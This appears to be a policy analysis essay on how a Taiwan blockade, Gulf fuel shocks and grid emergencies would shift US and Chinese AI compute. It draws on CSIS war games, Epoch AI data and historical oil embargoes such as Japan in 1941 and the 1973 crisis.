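Taiwan got through 2026 by buying fuel from other suppliers, which it could not do if China stopped all fuel shipments. All of Taiwan's LNG arrives at three terminals: Yung-An, Taichung and Guantang (Taipei Times, 2026).

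Retired admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is legally an act of war but a quarantine is not. Beijing could describe its coast guard's inspections as law enforcement inside its own country, however much force backed them.

Even a mild quarantine would shrink Taiwan's gas reserve. About one LNG tanker arrives each day. If inspections delayed every tanker by five days, Taiwan would burn five days of gas before the next one arrived, and its reserve would fall from 12 days of supply to 7. China could then lengthen or shorten the delay depending on how Taipei responded.

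Shipping companies might stop sailing to Taiwan before China forced them to. All the experts Cancian and colleagues interviewed thought commercial lines would obey Chinese notices to keep out. Most charter contracts also have a clause ending insurance cover in the area if fighting breaks out between any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Taiwan would then depend on ships that it or the United States controlled, and LNG tankers are the hardest to find. In the war games, Taiwan could normally buy only one a week.

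The CSIS project ran 26 games set in 2028. In 21 of them, staff fixed how far each side would escalate and simulated 20 weeks. Outside experts played the other five freely for three to five simulated weeks. The researchers also calculated what would happen if nothing reached Taiwan.

| Time since a total blockade began | Electricity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Normal, less voluntary savings | Factories run on stored fuel |
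| Weeks 3–8 | About 73% of normal | Gas is gone. Chip production continues and other manufacturing halves |
| Weeks 9–20 | About 24% | Coal is gone. Nearly all chip production stops |
| From week 21 | About 17% | Oil is gone. Only emergency services have reliable power |

In the CSIS model, the fabs ran for about eight weeks. That is probably slightly too long for Taiwan today, because the model kept the last reactor running, which supplied 6% of generating capacity. Singleton and Montgomery expect power generation to fall by half within weeks, roughly what would happen if the gas ran out and nothing replaced it. The CSIS figure for generation is higher partly because the model moves coal from industry to power plants and allows private oil-fired generators. Under the assumed rationing order, the fabs would keep all or nearly all of their supply at either level of generation until the coal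 ran out.

With two extra weeks of fuel in storage and strict rationing from the start, chip production did not fall by half until week 12. In a variant with no nuclear power, less coal, more gas and slightly more renewables, electricity supply was down to 18% of demand by week 8. Taiwan's own plan for 2030 is 50% gas, 20% coal and 30% renewables, which would make the fabs safer only if the wind and solar farms get built. If Taiwan met that plan and held 14 days of gas, the formula above would give 50 days at 60% of normal consumption, longer than today. If it cut coal but renewables stayed at 13%, with gas making up the difference, it would have about 37 days.

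When some ships got through, the result depended on who was willing to fight.

| China's action | Response | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan's forces stay near its own coast | Below 50% from week 9 |
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan's navy and air force attack the boarders | Low of 61%, normal by week 14 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan's forces stay near its own coast | About 30% from week 8 |
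| Submarines and mines | Taiwan hunts the submarines without US forces | About 80% for six weeks, a third by week 10 |
| Open attacks on ships at sea | US and Taiwanese warships escort convoys | Low of 35%, restored within 20 weeks |

The second row is the only one in which Taiwan's fabs would have kept a protected supply throughout. The convoys worked, but Taiwan and the United States lost over a hundred merchant ships, and both sides lost dozens of warships. Limits on the fighting did not hold reliably either, and two of the five free games ended with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

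The games excluded nuclear weapons, assumed that Taiwan would resist, and had no participants from China. They also left out a counter-blockade of China's trade, which might make Beijing stop sooner. But the finding that Taiwan's gas ran out in about ten days in every scenario depends on few of these assumptions.

Even with full power, Taiwan's chip factories would add nothing to anyone's compute without flights. The raw materials are light enough to fly in, but civilian aircraft would need waivers to carry some of the hazardous chemicals and gases. The finished chips also have to leave by air.

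In July 2026, Taiwan's government ran wargames and field drills for an energy crisis after Chinese coast guard ships widened their patrols east of the island and simulated a blockade, according to TVBS's *紐時示警中共「準封鎖」！台灣天然氣僅撐11天 賴總統急兵推* (2026). TVBS reported that the island had 11 days of natural gas in reserve.

### What a halt would do to the world's compute

Suppose the installed compute stock doubles every M months, and then no new chips arrive for T months. Without the halt, the stock would have grown to 2^(T/M) times its starting size. With the halt it stays where it was, if owners retire nothing. It therefore ends up below its trend by

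shortfall = 1 − 2^(−T/M)

With a ten-month doubling time, a six-month halt leaves the stock of AI compute about a third below trend. Growth has recently been faster. In *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months (likely range six to eight). It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which works out to a doubling time of seven and a half months.

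| Length of halt | Shortfall if the stock doubles every 7 months | Shortfall if it doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 19% |
| 6 months | 45% | 34% |
| 12 months | 70% | 56% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts total AI chip sales at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. From that base, a six-month halt would prevent about 12 million H100-equivalents of growth expected at the faster rate. If growth then resumed at its old pace, the stock would stay 45% below its old trend, or six months behind it.

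Fabs outside Taiwan would reduce the shortfall in proportion to their share of new compute. If they kept supplying about 10%, the six-month shortfall would be 40% instead of 45%, assuming their chips could also be packaged outside Taiwan.

Inventories also help. Electronics makers usually run through their stocks in two to three months, according to The Asia Business Daily, though stocks of AI chips may be smaller because buyers were already waiting months for delivery. But a restarted fab needs about three months to finish its first chips. The two effects roughly cancel, so the table is a reasonable guide to how long the fabs are stopped.

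Taiwan's chip factories could not run through a total six-month blockade without imported fuel. If they ran for the first eight weeks, they would be stopped for about four months, and the world's stock of chips would end up about a third below trend. If chips also could not leave the island during those eight weeks, the shortfall would be closer to 45%.

### Whether the United States or China would lose more

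China would lose more than the United States in the wider economy. Cancian and colleagues summarise several estimates in which a war over Taiwan costs China several times as much, and only Taiwan loses more. The United States might still lose 5 to 10% of its GDP in a year of fighting.

In AI the positions are reversed. In the earlier example, a halt in Taiwan cut American companies' yearly additions of compute from 100 units to 10, and Chinese companies' from 30 to 24. Suppose American companies start with 100 units and Chinese companies with 20. After a normal year they would have 200 and 50, a ratio of four to one. After a year without Taiwanese chips they would have 110 and 44, or two and a half to one. The United States would still lead, but its lead would shrink much faster than in a normal year.

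China might also avoid some of the loss. Trade experts told the CSIS team that Beijing could let its own trade with Taiwan continue through a blockade, as the Union allowed some Southern cotton north during the American Civil War. Chinese factories would then keep receiving Taiwanese chips for as long as the fabs had power.

Whether this makes a blockade more likely depends on how important Chinese leaders think AI is. If they see it as one industry among many, the prospect of a deep recession and war with the United States should deter them, since they would gain only a few months in relative compute. But if they expect the AI race to decide the balance of power, and expect to lose it, halting Taiwan's fabs becomes one of the few ways to slow the leader quickly. Beijing's claim to Taiwan predates the AI race, so the chips are more likely to affect when China starts a blockade, or how long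 it keeps one up, than to be the main cause.

The silicon shield also works against China, because the war games suggest that Taiwan can't beat a military blockade without American escorts. This gives Beijing a reason to prefer a quarantine, which would leave it to Washington to start any fight. At the CSIS launch, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities doubted that other countries would readily join a coalition, since having ships diverted a little further out to sea is not an existential threat to most of them.

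Webster warned that a non-military energy blockade could come in 2028 or 2029, according to SETN's *中國不動武也能封鎖台灣？*. CSIS reports that Taiwan could not restart a reactor before 2028. CPC has agreed to invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan gas project and to buy 6 million tonnes of LNG a year from it, according to Focus Taiwan's *CPC to invest up to US$4.4 billion in Alaska LNG project* (2026). But production is still years away, and the tankers would have to reach the same three terminals.

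## Whether a shock moves computing power to the United States or to China

A halt in Taiwan would cost American AI companies more than Chinese ones, but many energy shocks begin elsewhere. Which side they hurt depends on what each side is short of. A developer needs both chips and the electricity to run them, so

usable compute = the smaller of (chips owned) and (chips its power supply can run)

Suppose American companies own 110 units of chips but have power for only 100, while Chinese companies own 30 and have power for 60. If both sides lose a tenth of their power, the Americans lose 10 units of compute and the Chinese lose none. If both lose a tenth of their chips instead, the Americans lose 1 unit and the Chinese lose 3. This example describes real companies only roughly, since many American developers are waiting for chips as well as power.

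### American gas during the Gulf war

Gas generates 40% of American electricity, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), but only 3% of mainland China's, according to Epoch AI. Despite its greater reliance on gas, the United States has some protection from a gas shock because it produces its own gas and could not export much more of it when the war began.

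Full LNG terminals kept American gas prices from following prices abroad. Traders who cannot ship an extra cargo have no reason to buy extra gas at home, so a higher foreign price enriches the companies that already hold export capacity without raising the domestic price. Argus Media's *US LNG margins soar on Hormuz disruption* (2026) reported that American terminals had run at 94% of peak capacity in the 30 days to 2 March, which left little room for more shipments.

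On 24 April, the benchmark price of gas was 35% higher in Europe and 51% higher in East Asia than before the closure, according to the EIA, while the American benchmark, Henry Hub, was 9% lower. In a plant that turns half of the gas's heat into electricity, the fuel for a kilowatt-hour cost about 11 cents at the East Asian price of $16.02 per million British thermal units. At $3.48, the EIA's October estimate of the average American price for 2026, the fuel costs 2.4 cents.

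American export capacity then grew, which could have ended this protection. EIA's *U.S. LNG exports rose 23% in the first half of 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in exports to new capacity. Yet the October estimate of the 2026 Henry Hub gas price was slightly below the 2025 average of $3.53. After a warm start to November, the EIA cut its winter price forecast to $2.87, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026). American supply has so far kept up with the new terminals and domestic demand.

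Americans were not protected from higher oil prices, because they pay roughly the world price for oil. The EIA expected petrol to average $3.91 a gallon in 2026, up from $3.10. Higher oil prices affect data centres mainly through construction costs and interest rates.

### Waiting for power in the United States

American data centres have cheap fuel but often wait years to use it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites a tracking website's count of over 3,000 operating American data centres, which use 49.2 gigawatts. Sites under construction would need another 69.6 gigawatts, and planned sites 276.3. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 70 gigawatts short of power in 2028, or 33 gigawatts short after counting generation that companies build for themselves. Such forecasts may overstate the shortage, since developers often request power for one project in several places.

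The waits have several causes. Newkirk and colleagues report that queues for a grid connection exceed five years in some regions and that manufacturers quote four to seven years for new gas turbines. Transformers, the special steel inside them and high-voltage circuit breakers have long backlogs. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) cites an IEA estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies.

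Since idle chips cost far more than electricity, companies will pay heavily to shorten these waits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that each quarter's delay to a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion in revenue. That is roughly twice what H100 rents would suggest, though newer chips earn more per watt and Huang, who sells chips, benefits from a high estimate. In Mississippi, Elon Musk's company xAI has installed eight generators converted from aircraft engines.

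Some of the equipment that would shorten the queue comes from China. Wen Yonggang of Nanyang Technological University told Yew and Wen that the United States doesn't make enough transformers and relies heavily on imports, including from China. New power plants also depend on Chinese equipment. According to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), developers planned to add 43.4 gigawatts of solar and 24 gigawatts of batteries in 2026, nearly four-fifths of all planned capacity, but only 6.3 gigawatts of gas. Chinese factories supply most of the world's solar panels and battery cells (Mackenzie and Sahay, *Dawn of the Electric World Order*, 2026). American tariffs have pushed buyers towards panels made elsewhere, which reduces this dependence but doesn't end it.

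If Beijing stopped selling this equipment, existing American data centres would keep running, but the queue would get longer and new projects would open late over several years. A cutoff would therefore be a useful way to slow a rival that expects to race for a decade, but it would do little to stop one that is close to a decisive model.

Local politics can lengthen the queue too. A Virginia legislative report cited by Newkirk and colleagues found that data-centre growth could add $37 a month to a typical household's electricity costs. *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Texas froze grid connections and air permits for new data centres in August, pending an audit. It also reports that developers cancelled at least 21 large American projects between July and 4 November, compared with 23 in all of 2025.

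In the article's next scenario, every American project not yet under construction stops. Capacity would level off around 2028 at 120 to 150 gigawatts, two to two and a half times today's level. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as better chips, would still grow about sixfold a year, instead of 12- to 15-fold, because chips would do twice as much work per watt each year and algorithms would improve threefold. China could match the algorithms more easily than the chips, so even a country with a fixed power supply could keep gaining ground on a rival that cannot buy the newest chips.

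### China's fuel imports

China imports most of its oil and a large share of its gas, and the war in the Gulf made both more expensive, but its power system barely depends on either. If every gas-fired plant in the country stopped, China would lose about 320 terawatt-hours a year, equal to about eight months of growth in its electricity use at the 2025 rate. Electricity use grew by 5% that year to 10,400 terawatt-hours, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026).

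Mackenzie and Sahay argue that energy security, more than climate policy, drove China's switch to electricity, after the 2003 Iraq war exposed the risks of relying on foreign oil. Domestic coal, hydropower, wind and solar cannot yet replace the oil that ships, aircraft and chemical plants use. A long closure would still hurt the Chinese economy and might leave less money for AI, but it would not stop data centres from running.

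The crisis has also helped some Chinese industries. Nigeria's imports of Chinese solar panels in March were more than five times their level a year earlier, and governments that want to buy less foreign fuel will need more of the equipment China makes.

### The electron gap

In October 2025 OpenAI warned the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that the United States was falling behind China in electricity. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025) called the difference an "electron gap". China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. The company asked for a national project to add 100 gigawatts a year.

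The gap widened in 2025 and has probably narrowed since. The Chinese figures below for 2025 and 2026 come from the growth in total capacity, which reached 3,890 gigawatts at the end of 2025 (Porylo, *China Installed Power Capacity Up 16% Y/Y In 2025*) and 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October 2026 (Yicai, *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%*, 2026).

| Period | Added in China | Added in the United States | Ratio |
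|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW | 8 to 1 |
| 2025 | About 540 GW | 53 GW | 10 to 1 |
| 2026 | About 410 GW (12 months to October) | 86 GW (planned) | 5 to 1 |

The last ratio is based on American developers finishing everything they planned, which they rarely do. The country's five-year plan calls for another 1,500 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030, or 300 a year. That would be well below China's recent pace, but still three times what OpenAI asked of the United States.

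Capacity is a poor measure of electricity production, because solar panels produce nothing at night and wind turbines stop in calm weather. Wind and solar made up more than 430 of the 540 gigawatts that China added in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). They accounted for 47.3% of the country's capacity but 22% of its output, so a gigawatt of wind or solar produced about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of other capacity. The American figures also include batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any.

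The gap in output is smaller, with China generating 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to Yew and Wen. China's consumption grew by about 500 terawatt-hours that year, slightly more than all the world's data centres used. Growth slowed sharply in 2026. Yicai reports that output from larger power companies rose only 1.8% in the first ten months, while capacity rose 10.9%. The average Chinese power plant ran for 2,406 hours in those months, 214 fewer than in the same period of 2025. That fall partly reflects the growing share of solar and wind, so it does not prove that China has a tenth more power to spare at any given moment.

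Neither country is close to running out of electricity for AI. Running 15 million H100s, roughly the total in Epoch AI's sales data, would take about 118 terawatt-hours a year before cooling, which is 1.1% of China's generation and 2.7% of America's. The race depends much more on how quickly each country can bring a gigawatt to a particular site than on total supply. China has an advantage there too. *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (Xie, 2026) reports that in May China opened its first large project to supply data centres directly with renewable power, in the northwestern region of Ningxia. The project has 500 megawatts of solar, with 1.5 gigawatts of wind to follow.

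OpenAI stood to benefit from the alarm it raised. Its earlier blueprint, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), asked for faster permits, federal loan guarantees and priority access to turbines and transformers. It also concedes that electricity isn't the only limit, warning that a conflict or blockade in East Asia would stall AI development by interrupting the supply of chips.

### What spare power is worth without chips

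According to Yew and Wen, Elon Musk expects China to end up well ahead of everyone else in computing power, in part because its electricity supply is larger and growing faster than America's. Xie argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so developers will compete on price, which will depend on the cost of electricity. Both arguments depend on China being able to get enough chips.

At present, even free electricity would cut the cost of renting an H100 by only about 7%. Xie's argument would be stronger if chips were much cheaper.

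Spare electricity is more useful to China as a way to make up for less efficient chips. Suppose a Chinese chip does half as much work per kilowatt-hour as an American one. A Chinese developer could then match a one-gigawatt American site with two gigawatts, which its grid could probably supply sooner than an American grid could supply one. But the developer would also need more chips, and extra power can't make up for a shortage of them.

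China is making more AI chips. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the country's first entirely home-made cluster of 100,000 AI chips began operating in Zhengzhou in the summer of 2026. If used only to answer users' requests, it could meet 5 to 10% of Chinese demand. That is an achievement, but it also shows that China needs far more computing power than any one site can supply.

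American chip controls have pushed Chinese developers to save compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods such as compressing models and making them cheaper to run. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800s, Nvidia chips designed to comply with the export rules of the time. The study can't show that the controls alone caused the shift, because developers everywhere want cheaper models. Still, a company short of chips and rich in electricity has good reason to save compute.

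China's spare power would matter most if the chip shortage ended. In the example at the start of this section, Chinese companies had 30 units of chips and enough power for 60. If Washington relaxed its export controls and they bought another 30, they could switch them on immediately. American companies that bought another 30 would not have the power to run them. The spare power therefore gives China little compute today, but it would let China catch up quickly after a change in policy or a breakthrough in its own fabs.

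### Grid emergencies in the United States

Data centres can also drop off the grid because of an ordinary domestic fault. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused several brief dips in voltage. About 60 data centres switched to backup power, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Their computers kept running, but the sudden loss of demand endangered the supply to everyone else, because too much generation can destabilise a grid just as too little can. Operators had to reduce output from power plants and bring the voltage back down.

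Gigawatt-scale sites could make such events larger. Training is difficult for a grid to supply even when nothing fails, because thousands of chips start and stop work together. Newkirk and colleagues note that a single server, which usually holds eight chips, can change its power demand by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and that servers across a whole cluster do this at the same time. The AI industry's own demand could therefore start a shock to American AI.

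Under American rules, new data centres are increasingly among the first to lose power in a shortage. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers users of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must be ready for the grid operator to disconnect them when it has to impose blackouts. The operator can also tell large sites with backup generators to run them or use less power. The disconnection rule does not apply to older data centres, so the newest sites, which usually have the best chips, would be the most exposed in a Texas emergency.

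PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and for Washington DC, has no equivalent law. In an emergency, it first calls on customers who have agreed to cut their use for payment. If that is not enough, it orders utilities to reduce demand, and the utilities decide which neighbourhoods and businesses lose power. In January 2026, PJM's board proposed requiring large new users that do not bring their own generation to accept cuts before the grid reaches an emergency.

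The federal government can also let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres before they resort to blackouts. The US energy secretary issued emergency orders allowing this in Texas and PJM during a severe winter storm that same month. A data centre running on its generators comes off the grid but can keep its chips running until the diesel runs out.

Most developers gain by accepting the risk of such cuts in exchange for an earlier grid connection. A site that loses 50 hours of power a year does 0.6% less computing, but connecting a year earlier gives it 8,760 more hours. In 2025, OpenAI asked regulators to offer this trade and said it already used systems that could take training runs offline at short notice. An emergency lasting weeks would be more serious, but American outages that long have mostly followed hurricanes and ice storms, which strike one region, while companies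 have data centres in several.

### Power shortages in China

In recent years, China has rationed electricity on a larger scale than the United States. In September 2021 coal became so expensive that power plants lost money at the regulated electricity price, and many cut production. About 20 provinces limited supply to factories. In August 2022 a drought struck Sichuan, which gets roughly 80% of its electricity from hydropower, and the province ordered most industrial users to close for six days, then extended the closure to about eleven. Both times, officials tried to protect households at the expense of industry.

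An AI developer in China could not count on being exempt from a future order to cut power use. Chengdu and Chongqing, in the area hit by the 2022 drought, form one of the hubs in a national programme to build data centres inland, and several other hubs depend heavily on wind and solar power. But officials who treat AI as a national priority would have good reason to close aluminium smelters and cement plants first. A gigawatt of data centres uses a tiny part of the supply of a province the size of Sichuan, so sparing them would take little power from other users.

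China's new wind and solar farms make a repeat of the 2021 power shortages less likely, because they save coal for hours with little wind or sun. They help less in a drought that comes with a heatwave, when reservoirs are low and air conditioners run into the evening after solar output has ended. Even then, a company could move work to data centres in another province if it had spare machines there. That would be harder if a shortage of chips is what limits Chinese AI, because few companies leave scarce chips idle.

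### The likely loser from each shock

A shock in the Gulf, a grid failure or a Chinese drought would probably each change the balance of compute by only a few percent or for only a few weeks. Under the commitment-problem argument, shifts that small or brief give neither side much reason to attack. A blockade of Taiwan is the exception, and it would hurt the leading side more.

| Shock | Effect on American AI | Effect on Chinese AI | Likely loser |
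|---|---|---|---|
| Long closure of the Strait of Hormuz | Gas stays cheap, but construction and borrowing cost more | Oil and LNG cost more, but electricity supply barely changes | Neither by much. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are more exposed |
| Blockade of Taiwan | Most new chips stop arriving | A smaller share of new chips stops arriving | The United States |
| American grid emergency | New sites lose grid power for hours or days | None | The United States, briefly |
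| Chinese drought or coal shortage | Some imported equipment arrives late | Factories close first, and some data centres may lose power for days or weeks | China, slightly |

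## What past oil shocks did to relations between rivals

Hostile states have cut off each other's oil or gas several times in the past century. These cases help test two of the views above, that such losses push rivals towards conflict and that shared dependence restrains them. In 1941 Japan went to war less than five months after losing its oil supply. In 1956, 1973 and 2022, countries that lost fuel did not go to war with the states that withheld it.

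### The embargo against Japan

In 1941 Japan imported 90% of its oil, and 75 to 80% of those imports came from the United States, which had produced 63% of the world's oil the year before. The only other convenient source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that Japan's war in China, which began in 1937, had made it more dependent on American fuel.

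Washington responded to that war by ending sales to Japan of aviation fuel in July 1940, scrap iron in September, and iron ore and steel in December. It kept selling ordinary oil. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, had warned in 1939 that an oil cutoff would probably send the Japanese fleet to seize the Dutch East Indies, according to the naval affairs site CIMSEC. In 1941 the U.S. State Department gave other reasons for continuing oil sales, saying that most Americans wanted to stay out of any fighting and that other oil producers would not join an embargo unless the United States promised them military help.

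On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders decided to expand into Indochina and Thailand even if this risked war with Britain and the United States, as Morton recounts in *Japan's Decision for War*. Later that month Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of the Dutch oilfields. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States.

Roosevelt did not intend to stop the oil. Under his order, Japan needed an export licence and a permit to release dollars for each purchase, and he planned to tighten this "noose" only now and then. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, made sure Japan received neither. Roosevelt discovered in August that no oil was leaving and let the ban stand. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade.

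Japanese officials then worked out how long their oil would last. The stocks equaled 18 to 24 months of normal use, according to Record. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. But Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, warned on 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July even with strict limits on civilian use.

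The estimates differed, but each implied a date when Japan would run out of oil, and the longer Japan waited, the less time it could fight. For example, if the stocks would have lasted 24 months in peacetime or 18 months in war, Japan could have fought for 15 months after waiting four months, but for only nine after waiting a year.

Several leaders thought war was a mistake. Nagano advised the Emperor to abandon the alliance with Germany and reach an agreement with the United States. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, predicted two months before it that Japan could not win a long war. On 6 September the government agreed to keep negotiating while preparing to fight by the end of October. The army and navy chiefs soon demanded a decision by 15 October, citing falling supplies and the effect of the weather on operations.

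The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, wanted more time for diplomacy. He resigned in mid-October after the war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to consider withdrawing from China, and Tojo replaced him. On 5 November the new government set a deadline of 25 November for a deal, later extending it to the 29th. The United States would restore trade only if Japan gave up its alliance with Germany and left both China and Indochina. American officials drafted a temporary compromise, which the US army and navy favoured, but dropped it after China and Britain protested. The Japanese carriers sailed on 26 November and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, Hawaiian time.

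Record describes a Japanese fear that closely resembles the commitment problem. If Japan left China to get its oil back, nothing would stop the Americans from using the same threat to demand Manchuria and then Korea. Washington could not credibly promise to keep supplying oil once it resumed shipments.

### Whether oil caused the Pacific War

Morton says Japan was moving towards war because it was short of oil. Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, quoted in Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 16 Overview*, calls oil "central to Japan's decision". Walker's *Oil Empire and Japan's Southern Advance* (2024) also treats the Pacific War as a war for resources, in which Japan sought energy independence.

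Meierding disagrees. She argues that Japan would not have fought for oil if it had not already been at war in China, and she classes the seizure of the Dutch oilfields as a campaign within that war. The order of events gives her some support, since the army's 1936 programme already called for expansion into Southeast Asia and the decision of 2 July came before the freeze. But at that point Japan had accepted a risk of war without choosing war. Konoye was still resisting war in October, and the case for a quick decision relied heavily on the falling oil stocks. The embargo seems to have led Japan to set a timetable for war.

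Copeland, whose trade-expectations theory predicts war when a state expects to lose vital trade, thinks the embargo also decided whom Japan fought. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) discusses his book and includes his reply. He argues that Japan was determined to attack someone and would have used renewed American oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union. In his view, Roosevelt kept the sanctions, knowing they would draw Japan south, because he wanted the Soviet army free to fight Germany. Copeland admits that this reading is controversial. Record mentions evidence for it but considers Roosevelt's motives unclear.

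Japan could have tried to take the Dutch oil without attacking American territory. In *Japan's target*, the historian Akira Iriye says this might have made sense "in pure logic", but nobody knew whether Britain or the United States would help the Dutch. Japan's army at first liked the idea of bypassing the Philippines. The navy objected that American forces there would threaten the sea route to the oil.

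Japan's internal politics also mattered. Benjamin Fordham, one of Copeland's critics in the roundtable, points out that pressures including assassinations had helped bring uncompromising leaders to power. Other leaders facing the same embargo might have given way.

The simple model of preventive war fits 1941 only partly. American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's. If Japan had a 10% chance of winning in 1941 and none later, the model's condition for war, D × V > 1 − p, held only if its leaders valued the future at more than nine times the present. But Japan's leaders hoped the Americans would tire of fighting and settle, so they probably rated their chances higher than that. Washington also offered much less than the rising state in the model, which gives up all of today's prize to avoid war.

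This case qualifies the restraint view, since trade restrains a government only while it still has trade to lose. Japan negotiated for months to get its oil back. By November it had lost most of its foreign trade, so it had little left to lose in a war with the United States.

### The 1973 embargo

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut their output and banned sales to the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. The price of crude rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January. The producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974, although prices stayed high.

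American officials considered taking the oil by force. British files released in 2004 show that British intelligence took the possibility seriously and expected any landing to target Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi. In 1975 the Congressional Research Service studied such an operation and concluded that success would depend on capturing the oil installations with little damage and on the Soviet Union staying out. The Ford administration decided against an attack because it would cost too much, Meierding wrote for Good Authority.

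The consuming countries did not fight each other during the 1973–74 oil embargo. Japan and several European governments moved closer to the Arab position and sought their own supply deals, which annoyed the US government. Oil companies sent more non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries, which spread the shortage among the consuming countries. In 1974 most of the large consumers agreed to share oil in an emergency.

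The 1973 oil shock helped America's main rival, the Soviet Union, which exported oil and earned more as prices rose, while the United States and its allies fell into recession. The two superpowers had a nuclear scare that October, but it was over possible Soviet intervention in Egypt. The lack of a clash over oil is weak evidence against the view that such shocks make conflict between rivals more likely, because the recession barely changed either side's chance of winning a war.

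The longer-term effects were less peaceful. In 1980 President Carter declared that the United States would use force to stop any outside power from gaining control of the Persian Gulf, and the American military presence there grew. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the concluding chapter of her book on oil wars, Meierding argues that this presence strengthened Saddam Hussein's belief that Washington meant to overthrow him, and that this fear was his main reason for invading Kuwait in 1990. Policies meant to protect against the next shock can therefore contribute to a war years later.

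### Suez in 1956 and Russian gas in 2022

Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 after it nationalised the Suez Canal, through which much of their oil came. Egypt blocked the canal, saboteurs cut a pipeline across Syria, and Saudi Arabia stopped selling oil to both attackers. Only the United States could have quickly replaced the lost supplies. President Eisenhower, who opposed the invasion, withheld oil and financial help until Britain and France agreed to leave. They withdrew their troops by Christmas, and the United States began sending oil.

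Russia had less success with gas. In 2021 it supplied about 40% of the EU's gas imports. After invading Ukraine, it cut deliveries in stages and stopped the main pipeline to Germany at the end of August 2022. European gas prices rose to more than ten times their normal level. The EU bought liquefied natural gas (LNG) from the United States and other suppliers, used less gas and continued to arm Ukraine. Poorer countries such as Pakistan and Bangladesh could not pay as much for LNG and had blackouts. The cutoff was mostly a price shock for Europe but contributed to a physical shortage in South Asia.

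Eisenhower succeeded partly because Britain had no other source of help, and partly because leaving Egypt, though humiliating, did not threaten Britain's survival or its alliance with the United States.

### What the systematic studies found

Individual cases can be cherry-picked, so several scholars have tried to count oil conflicts. Meierding examined 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained or was believed to contain oil or gas. They ranged from brief border violations to the world wars. None was what she calls a classic oil war, in which a country starts a major conflict mainly to get oil. She found about 20 minor clashes over oil, mostly without deaths, and none grew into a larger war.

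A few countries seized oilfields during wars that had begun for other reasons, as Germany tried to do in the Caucasus in 1942. Only Iraq, in 1990, attacked a neighbour for its oil outside a larger war, and it did so mainly because it feared the United States. Meierding concludes that a state will start such a war only if it believes that its survival is at stake and that foreign oil would help, has a weak oil-producing neighbour, and has tried everything else.

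The political scientist Jeff Colgan reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, mostly because he defines oil's role in war more broadly. In a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, he links between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 to oil. He counts eight ways oil can contribute to war, including fights to own it, fights over shipping routes and fear that one state will dominate the market.

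Colgan also found that oil-exporting states are 94% more likely than others to start wars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are Oil-Producing States Prone to War*. The risk is highest under revolutionary governments, whose leaders tolerate danger and can use oil income to ignore opposition at home. Colgan's work helps explain why energy shocks occur so often, but Meierding's is a better guide to how countries respond when they lose fuel, and it suggests that they tend towards restraint.

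In *Black Gold and Blackmail*, Kelanic asks how great powers prepare for the danger of having their oil cut off, which is closer to the question an AI developer facing a cutoff would ask. The answer depends on how far a country's needs exceed its own production and how easily an enemy could interrupt its imports. Muradova's review explains that a government can stockpile and produce more at home, form alliances with oil states, or conquer them. Kelanic finds that great powers choose conquest only when the gap between needs and production is large and imports are easy to stop.

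The evidence comes from 11 full case studies and two shorter ones, covering Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan. The sample is small, but it includes both governments that chose conquest and governments that chose less drastic responses, so comparing them can show what set the two groups apart.

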